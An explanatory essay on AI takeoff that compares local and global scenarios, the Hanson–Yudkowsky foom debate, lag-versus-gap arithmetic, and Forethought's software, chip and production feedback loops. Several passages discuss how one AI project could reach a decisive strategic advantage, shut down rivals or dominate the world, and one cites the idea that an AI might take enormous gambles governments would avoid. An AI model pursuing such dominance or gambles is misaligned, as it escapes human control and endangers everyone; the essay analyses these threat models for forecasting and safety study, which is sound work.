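# The shape and spread of AI takeoff: local or global, staggered or simultaneous

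## What takeoff means, and the ways it can be uneven

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, with large effects on research and economic growth. Forecasters distinguish takeoff from "timelines", which concern how soon it will begin. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines takeoff as the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

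In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human intellect could also design better machines, which could in turn design better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to him. The term now covers any rapid AI progress that AI itself drives, and most people who expect a quick takeoff have this mechanism in mind. A takeoff could also happen without an intelligence explosion, for instance if human researchers kept improving AI at a steady rate.

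### Measures of speed

The best-known measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the calendar time from human-level AI to radically superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the model behind these categories, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). The system reaches the "crossover" at some point after human level, when its own work supplies most of that effort. Later, a single system matches the combined ability of human civilization. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after the crossover because a smarter system is better at improving itself,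 so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about a year and a half for takeoff at full speed. Bostrom's scheme would class that as moderate, though many people would now call it fast. Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. The AI Futures Project starts from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and stops at AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), and stops at 100%. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give quite different durations for takeoff.

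A takeoff's duration also doesn't show how its pace changes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an illustrative 18-month takeoff in which better models speed up research. Capability reaches the halfway point on Gan's index after about 15 of the 18 months.

The main alternative to measuring takeoff in calendar time is to measure it by how world output departs from its trend, which doesn't require agreement on what counts as human-level. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases where output doubled abruptly by the same standard, meaning that it doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling over four times as long. It found such cases only before 3000 BC.

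Economic output and AI capability can grow at different paces. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, that capability could leap inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results, so the economy would look normal in the middle of a takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the reverse. If AI improves gradually but drives only a tiny part of the economy at first, it barely affects total output until it is close to dominating the economy, and output then jumps.

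There are other ways to measure takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra calls both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" very slippery terms. She prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* measures takeoff by how much useful work people can do during the transition on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Some writers say "slow" when they mean smooth, though a smooth takeoff can be over in a year. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage in its title.

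When studying who gets ahead, calendar time is a better measure of takeoff speed than output, because output depends partly on how widely people use AI, which is part of what we want to find out.

### Uneven between whom

The speed of takeoff doesn't determine whether everyone speeds up together. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the debates about AI risk, treats speed and distribution as separate outputs of its model, and its comparison of well-known positions shows fairly clearly why. It describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting the economy to double every few weeks or months, with AI capability spread across many comparably powerful systems. It describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in a long-running debate on the subject, as expecting explosive growth with capability concentrated in one or a few systems, and Christiano as expecting both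 an intelligence explosion and wide distribution. All three positions involve growth far beyond anything in modern history, but two of them have capability spread widely.

The speed of takeoff and its concentration are separate but related questions. The same work argues that faster takeoff makes concentration more likely, because a leading project may pull away faster than others can imitate it. But it also allows that an intelligence explosion could accelerate every project uniformly, so that none gets the chance to pull away.

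Unevenness comes in three kinds, depending on what one compares.

Takeoff can be uneven between *projects*. It is local if a single project far outpaces the rest of the world, and global (or distributed) if many projects and economies advance together, with none far ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson describes an extreme local scenario in order to criticise it. In that scenario, a small team with a single AI system and tiny resources by world standards finds a major innovation in software architecture, which lets it find several more. Within days to months, the system becomes more powerful than the entire rest of the world economy.

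"Local" here means local to a project, not to a geographic area. A project with data centres on three continents could produce a local takeoff. If forty rival companies in one city all pulled away from the rest of the world together, the takeoff would be geographically concentrated but not local in this sense.

Takeoff is staggered between *countries* if AI transforms them one after another with long gaps between them, and simultaneous if it transforms them nearly all at once. The same terms apply to *sectors*. In Cotra's sketch of the classic fast takeoff, progress is briefly but extremely uneven between sectors. AI software improves beyond recognition within months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting AI then produces, in months or less, inventions that would have taken humans centuries. Sarma and colleagues describe more mundane reasons for sectors to diverge. Some industries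 must wait for regulators, robots or new infrastructure, however good the AI becomes.

### Lag and gap

The leader's advantage can be measured as a lag or a gap. The lag is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. The gap is the ratio of the leader's capability or output to the follower's at one moment.

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly three months later. If capability doubles every six months, three months is half a doubling, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the same three months hold three doublings, and the factor is 2^3 = 8. In general:

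gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The follower is equally competent and three months behind in both cases, but more progress happens in three months in the second. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Cotra raises the possibility that a six-month lead in AI could become a "centuries-long lead in weapons technology". Those centuries are years of research at the old human pace, so they describe a gap in capability rather than a lag in time.

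A ratio of 8 is hard to interpret for capability, which has no natural unit. Nobody can say what it would mean for one system to be eight times as intelligent as another. Ratios make sense for things one can count, such as output or the amount of work a fleet of AIs does. Gan uses an index from 0 to 1 and defines the gap as a difference, so figures from that model do not translate directly into ratios.

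Much of the literature measures *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company with twice as many chips as its rival and software that needs half the computation for the same result has four times the effective compute.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, whether by sale, publication, copying or theft. Writers use the word in two ways. In Gan's model, it means knowledge passing from the leading developer to a rival, which narrows the gap between those who build AI. Sarma and colleagues use it to mean the spread of finished AI through the economy, which narrows the gap between those who use it. *Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is diffusion in the first sense, since it lets a trailing developer acquire some of the leader's capability without seeing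 the leader's code.

### Four hard cases

A takeoff that lasts twenty years is slow, but if one project leads throughout, it could still be local, depending on the size of the lead. If capability doubles yearly and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader is twice as capable, which is a comfortable lead for a company but far short of world dominance. With a ten-year lead, it is about a thousand times as capable. There is no agreed threshold between these leads at which a takeoff becomes local, so it seems better to treat "local" as a matter of degree. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, is at the far end, as is Hanson's picture of a project that outweighs the rest of the world economy. The twenty-year example also shows that a project can get far ahead without a sudden leap. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists a view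 of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which the world changes a great deal beforehand and no project suddenly jumps past everyone else, yet one still ends up massively ahead, perhaps by investing far more than the others or by converting a small lead into a large one.

Suppose a takeoff lasts six months, and five companies stay within three weeks of each other throughout. (Bostrom would call this moderate, but most people would call it fast.) This takeoff seems global, and the lag between companies is small, but the gap in their capabilities depends on the doubling time. If capability doubles monthly, a three-week lead makes the first company about 1.6 times as capable as the last. If it doubles weekly, the factor is 8, and the leader may be able to do things that the fifth company cannot yet defend against. The takeoff could also be close to even between the leading projects but very uneven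 between countries, if all five companies are in the same one.

In the third case, one company is far ahead and sells its AI everywhere. The takeoff is local because capability is concentrated in that company, even though its AI is used globally and may transform countries and sectors simultaneously. Customers everywhere might grow richer together while depending on a single supplier, which could raise its prices, cut them off, or keep its best system for itself.

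This arrangement may not be very stable. Selling access exposes outputs that rivals can use for distillation, which tends to shrink the gap. The company may also come to find its AI more valuable in-house than on the market. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the faster the growth, the larger the returns from using AI to improve AI, and so the stronger the motive to keep innovations secret.

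The last case reverses the third. AI of the same quality is available in every country, perhaps from a dozen suppliers, but only a few countries put it to productive use, so the gap in output is large and may be growing. The transformation is staggered even though the takeoff may be global between projects. Access is a poor guide to economic effect even within rich countries. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its late-2022 launch, yet researchers following the Danish labour market still found minimal macroeconomic impact through early 2024. They also cite Ding's 2024 argument that shifts in power during past technological revolutions favoured the countries able to spread a technology through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it.

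### Families of model

Forecasters use several kinds of model to study takeoff. In growth-equation models, the rate at which AI improves depends on how good it already is. Ord traces several recent ones to semi-endogenous growth theory, an economic theory in which new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Compute-centric models such as Davidson's track effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can perform. Milestone models, of which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most prominent, predict when AI will reach a series of named capabilities, from automated coding to superintelligence. Task-based models divide AI research into tasks and show what happens as AI takes them over. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers,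 which is called a software intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues add expert surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation, and written scenarios. Many of the formal models track a single frontier, so they are much more useful for studying speed than evenness. Leader–follower models like Gan's include a second developer behind the first and let knowledge leak from one to the other.

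## The argument that one project will pull ahead, and the case against it

The best-known argument for a local takeoff comes from a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, which began as blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, and some later summaries. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a rise in one AI's ability that is both fast and local. It takes weeks or hours and leaves one system so much smarter than anything else that it can quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but across the whole economy.

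Yudkowsky's case has four premises:

- An AI that puts its intelligence into improving itself gets high returns.
- A few general insights matter more than a large number of small ones.
- The gains stay inside the project that makes them.
- The process is over before rivals can respond.

### High returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each neutron produces an average of k more neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. The first man-made pile to pass 1, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. A small share of its neutrons arrived late, and without that delay the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

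For AI, k measures how much further improvement each improvement produces. If k is below 1, self-improvement soon peters out. Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view as roughly that k will be slightly above 1, as it is for the world economy. On this view, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more work, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 on short timescales, because an AI can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

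His main evidence is a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments, and only a few hundred thousand generations of evolution separate the two. Yet humans are vastly more capable. If each step up in intelligence took exponentially more selection than the last, natural selection could hardly have produced this difference so quickly.

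One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in our ancestors, so the improvement took a lot of selection to produce. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but argues from population genetics that it leaves little room for diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. As s shrinks, the mutation spreads more slowly and becomes more likely to disappear. So if each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would have slowed drastically. He adds that intelligence should be easier for engineers to improve than it was for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead.

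This seems a fairly good argument against the idea that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens far above that level, where there are no examples. Yudkowsky also allows that small cognitive advantages may sometimes have brought disproportionate reproductive success, for instance if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. That would make the returns look better than they were.

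Hanson bases his reply on the history of tools. People have always used tools to improve other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually fast. But these bursts usually fade, and by his count no more than three in history greatly affected the world's growth rate. He imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries, and asks what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

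The closest real example he knows of is Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

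Yudkowsky answers that no earlier loop of this kind changed the brain itself. Farming, science and computers all left people with the same neurons, whereas an AI could use what it learns to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He uses "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build up advantages more than human teams with tools do.

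Engelbart's tools could speed up only part of his team's work, so his failure is weak evidence about an AI that could do all of it. It is better evidence about AI that automates some research tasks and leaves humans to do the rest.

### A few insights or a large stock of content

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that scores the two men's predictions, collects their statements on how much of intelligence depends on a few discoveries. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. If he was right, a small group with modest equipment might build superhuman AI first, which is why the debate so often returned to "a brain in a box in a basement".

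Hanson thought that ability depends mainly on content, everything a system or society has learned, and that no small team could produce enough of it. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected the size of insights to follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. He imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them alone in a forest, and argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has built up so much more content. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference.

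Yudkowsky replied that humans outcompete other animals that have been adapting for millions of years longer, and that they do it because of their architecture. In 2017 he saw DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a second example. It learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and in three days it surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Go is narrow, and DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a messier game with hidden information, did start from human games.

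### Whether the gains stay inside the project

Knowledge builds on knowledge in the ordinary economy, but it also crosses borders, which according to Yudkowsky is why the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire our ancestors' genes, so our ancestors moved further and further ahead of them. Whether an intelligence explosion is local depends a great deal on whether AI projects are more like countries or more like species in this respect.

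He sketches two extremes. In the local one, a few leading projects publish little and use designs so different that none can use another's code or learned knowledge. The leader finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that nobody else has, and its system can spread onto more and more hardware while still acting as a single agent. In the global one, very many projects use similar designs and trade improvements freely. They sell most innovations because an innovation earns far more on the market than in-house, just as a novelist earns more by selling a book to thousands of readers than by keeping it. Projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply.

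Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that the real world looked more like the local extreme. The AI designs he saw at conferences could not easily have exchanged anything with one another. He expected even AIs with the same design to have trouble sharing what they had learned. If each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, their thoughts would in effect be "written in a different language".

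Hanson thought the variety was just a sign of an immature field. New technologies tend to start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few, and commercial developers have strong reasons to match standards. He also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For example, the gap widens when past wins help a competitor win again, and it narrows when information leaks. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have eliminated every rival. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then, according to Hanson.

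Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, so the dispute was about how much each one mattered. He focused mostly on recursivity and on how advantages accumulate. If returns are high enough, he argues, one project will pull ahead regardless of the other conditions. He gives a deliberately absurd example in which a simple trick leads to superintelligence within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it.

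He had softened his position by 2013. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared techniques, and this, together with Hanson's argument about standards, persuaded him that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable". He still thought a local explosion was more likely, mostly because he expected such large returns on reinvestment. The premise that gains stay inside the project is therefore fairly weak unless returns are high. He also thought the two scenarios might be close enough in likelihood for policy to affect which one happened, for example by giving one well-intentioned project more money, computers and talented researchers than the others.

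A global explosion in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't have to include people. AIs could pass improvements to each other, but most wouldn't transfer to a human brain. Humans might end up like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital, while the AIs around them grew together.

### Finishing before rivals can respond

In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the nearest competitor starts out only seven days behind. The leader's ability then rises sharply near the end of the process, so its seven-day lead becomes a technological gap large enough for it to shut down or restrict any rival it chooses.

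Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a similar argument using evidence from past technology races. According to KatjaGrace's summary of its fifth chapter, the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their competitors. The book discusses bombs and space projects, whose lags span about that range. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

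Whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage then depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the follower is. If takeoff lasts days, a leader that is months ahead finishes before the follower starts, but if it lasts decades, a lag of months or a few years leaves both projects in takeoff at the same time. Moderate takeoffs could go either way. Bostrom adds that even a follower that has started its own takeoff may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest towards the end.

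How quickly a follower can copy the leader therefore matters. One reader in KatjaGrace's discussion took Bostrom to be saying that a rival with access to the leader's code would still need months to change its approach, and asked why the rival couldn't just run the code. Another suggested that the rival might be slow to accept that its own method was inferior, or might have different computers. Either problem could cause some delay, but a delay of months seems hard to count on if the leader's whole advantage is software that someone could steal.

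Past races also show that a long lead need not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom replies, in part, that human governments avoid enormous gambles and an AI might take them.

Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the wider economy before any such leap, objected that small groups with new technology normally sell it, because it is worth more when more people use it and because the rest of the world otherwise overtakes them. He added that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need its productivity to rise about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else, and would even then produce only a modest fraction of world output. But a project that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same output. Other participants pointed out that a project could dominate without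 producing most of the world's output, for instance by stealing resources or overpowering a few armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize an AI company's assets than the reverse.

Having the leading AI system also wouldn't necessarily put one actor ahead. KatjaGrace observes that if many different parties control copies of one system, the copies could together outperform all of humanity without giving anybody a strategic advantage. Most technologies have ended up controlled by many parties.

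AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common form of the objection to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which is that one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. The objection is persuasive against a small, previously unknown project, but less so against one that already has a large share of the world's AI researchers and chips.

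### The dispute as a set of inputs

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* breaks the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson into parts on which people can hold separate views. Its model concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do.

It predicts an explosion through software if further improvements do not become exponentially harder, there is no ceiling just above human ability, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. An explosion through hardware is also possible, even if no individual AI gets smarter, because AIs would design better chips, which would run more AIs to design still better ones.

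A separate part of the model deals with whether capability could jump around the human level without any self-improvement. A jump is more likely if few breakthroughs remain, because each one then covers more of the distance. "Few" means at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller breakthroughs. An intermediate case has three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 smaller breakthroughs. A jump could also occur if the last missing piece makes all the others work. This might happen with a computer emulation of a human brain, since 99% of an emulation is probably not 99% as useful as a complete one.

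The results feed into a module on whether human-level AI is distributed, which draws on Yudkowsky's two extremes. Its main inputs are as follows.

| Input | Favours one or a few projects | Favours many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Progress near the human level | A sudden jump, which one project reaches first | Continuous improvement |
| Fixed costs of development | High | Low |
| Trade in code and learned content | Difficult | Easy |
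| Gains from adding hardware | Large, so leaders can reinvest profits in a bigger lead | Small |
| Imitation | Harder than original discovery | Easier than original discovery |
| Innovations | Mostly secret | Mostly sold or published |
| Treatment of laggards | Leaders absorb or eliminate them | Leaders leave them alone |

The module covers only what happens by default. A government could also concentrate AI in one place by putting most of the world's research effort into a single project, and the model handles that route separately.

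Takeoff speed enters the module only indirectly, through inputs such as imitation and secrecy. The module can represent Yudkowsky's view that high returns tend to override other considerations, but it also lets someone accept high returns and still expect a global takeoff. It leaves open how much weight each input should have, which is what Yudkowsky and Hanson mostly disagreed about.

### A dilemma for fast takeoff

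Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a newer argument against a takeoff that lasts weeks or less. Such a takeoff requires both that intelligence speed up discovery by a large factor and that the discoveries take little time. Luuk argues that these two conditions conflict in the physical sciences.

The argument uses a toy model in which an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis and tests it. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it chooses the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

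β + (1 − β)r

Luuk sets β to 0.9 for a "superintelligent" agent and 0.1 for a "regular" one. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds 95% of the time and the regular one 55%, so the first is only about 1.7 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises, but it can never exceed 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

In the easiest simulation, the agent already has 70% of the knowledge it needs and no duds are added to the hypotheses. Superintelligence makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Adding three duds for every real hypothesis raises the speedup to 7.5 times, because the regular agent slows from about 22 steps to nearly 100 while the superintelligent agent goes only from 12 to 13.

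So intelligence helps most when it can avoid a lot of useless searching. Luuk argues that in the physical sciences, the problems where this is true are also the ones that require slow experiments. When each test takes 100 times as long, even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a comparable digital setting.

The simulation results bear on unevenness as well as speed. In the easy case, an ordinary rival finishes in less than twice the leader's time, so progress may be quick without putting anyone far ahead. In the digital case, tests require few resources and the superintelligent agent is 8.6 times as fast, so the takeoff could be both quick and uneven. Luuk accepts this exception. The exception is large because much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, although big training runs still take time and many chips.

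The toy model shows that slow tests set a minimum time for discovery, however well the agent chooses which tests to run. It can't show that the tests in AI research are slow. Its multipliers also don't measure anything about real AI systems, since the ceiling of 9 is just the chosen value of 0.9 divided by the chosen baseline of 0.1. With a baseline of 0.009, the ceiling is 100 and the simulated speedup reaches 55.

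The agent also can't run several tests at once or find a faster way to test, and Luuk describes the fixed testing time as the model's strongest structural assumption. Some discoveries make others possible, which Luuk regards as a small-scale form of self-improvement. But β stays the same throughout each run, so the agent never gets better at choosing, which is the kind of improvement Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The model also leaves out competitive races, so it can't show whether a leader would keep its discoveries to itself.

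### How the 2008 predictions fared

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about several things that would become clear before any takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, scores seven of them by whose readers would have been more surprised by the years that followed. It puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but acknowledges that different weights could produce a draw or a clear win for him. The last column below updates the assessment to late 2026.

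| Disagreement | Verdict in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Cyc, a database of hand-coded facts, was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky (it wasn't) | Unchanged |
| Whether AI would arrive before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little (it would) | Stronger for Yudkowsky |
| Whether AIs could easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson (they could) | Divided: outputs transfer easily, internal concepts much less so |
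| Whether one project's improvements would help others | Hanson (they would) | Still Hanson, though leading companies publish less |
| Whether algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson (they don't) | Still Hanson |
| Whether AI needs human content | Unclear | Needed at the start, but AI now goes well beyond it |
| Whether simple designs would handle many kinds of task | Unclear that Yudkowsky predicted it | They do, to a degree that favours Yudkowsky's general outlook |

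Commenters on the post objected most to the verdict on exchanging knowledge. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks works only if they share a starting point and their early training, and companies mostly train new language models from scratch. But distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require that shared start, and it was already common among hobbyists in 2023. Yudkowsky seems to have been largely right that AIs would not share an internal language, but wrong to conclude that their gains would not spread to one another.

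The growth in computing power is the clearest point in Hanson's favour. The post's author estimates in the comments that algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Some commenters replied that researchers' time was the real bottleneck, since nobody in 2012 would have known what to do with so many chips. That may be true, but no small project has yet built an AI as good as today's.

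Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a later discussion, he acknowledged that many interesting results came from huge amounts of computing power, which was much less true in 2008, but he blamed researchers' limitations rather than any basic fact about computer science. He also said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design and generalised more widely than he had argued AI would. He counts this as an error, but one that shows reality to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. The post reports looking for a clear prediction of this kind in the original debate and not finding one.

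Events since 2023 support him on generality. General-purpose models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2023, one commenter could reasonably write that the most exciting AI systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. The newer models also first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that content mattered. But it was much less of an obstacle than he thought, because a developer can copy most of it from the internet.

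Hanson was right about computing power, but this is mixed evidence for a global takeoff. If progress takes huge numbers of chips, a small team can't surprise the world, but few organisations can afford to compete. In the distributed-AI module, high fixed costs and large gains from hardware both favour concentration. The result so far is between the two men's views, with a handful of very large companies near the front, followers months behind, and AI on sale to the public throughout.

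None of this tests what happens when returns on self-improvement become very high. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and no company has pulled far ahead of the others. That is evidence against the version of Yudkowsky's argument in which a single project stumbles on self-improvement before anyone else. But several companies could still have self-improving AI at the same time, and the one slightly in front could pull far ahead.

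## Three feedback loops and the actors each one favours

The returns on self-improvement depend on what the AI is improving. A company can rewrite its own software alone, but it needs a long chain of suppliers to make better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. Different companies and countries control each loop, so who takeoff favours depends partly on which loop drives it.

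### How the loops work

In the *software loop*, AI does the research and engineering that staff at AI companies do now. It finds better training algorithms, produces better training data, or improves the way a finished model uses tools and computing time. The company builds these improvements into a better AI, which then looks for more. The main delay is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training run, is much quicker.

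In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan; and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories can then make better chips. AI developers use those chips to train and run better AI, which does more chip research. Factories can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but they have to wait for a new kind of ASML machine to be built and installed. Producing a large stock of the new chips then takes many more months.

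In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots mine and transport raw materials, build more chip factories, and run them. The extra chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots, which build factories faster. A new chip factory takes years to build, so this loop has the longest delay.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate their own work. Chip research relies on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, mostly outside AI companies, and many of its experiments are physical. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly relative to other areas of AI. Current models are still weak in several of these fields. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark covering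 eleven fields, including chip design, hardware design and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12% overall, though we can't tell from an overall score which field AI will automate first.

The loops add to each other. If the software loop is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion by itself. If it isn't, the software and chip technology loops together might still produce what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops together might produce a full-stack explosion.

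| Type of explosion | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | About 50% | 10^12 times | United States |
| AI-technology | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | 10^18 times | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10^23 times | The above, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

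All of these figures are Forethought's rough guesses. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure of 10^12 for software assumes that the first AI as good as top humans takes about 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, or 100,000 times as many as a human brain needs to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would give a factor of 10^5, and Forethought guesses that a further factor of 10^7 might be possible.

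### When a loop accelerates

Automating research speeds it up once. Whether research then keeps getting faster depends on the *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. In the software loop, the output is efficiency, or how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the loop can add AI researchers, so progress slows.

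Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. So:

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With r = 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes only 71% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2 and the third takes 3. After five doublings, or about 17 months, software is 32 times as efficient.

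With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. The first five doublings take 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, so the same 32-fold improvement takes more than 15 years, even though AI does all the work in both cases.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses evidence from several areas of AI. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 matched those of 2012 with an eighteenth of the computing power, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 18 months over the same period, r would be 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2.

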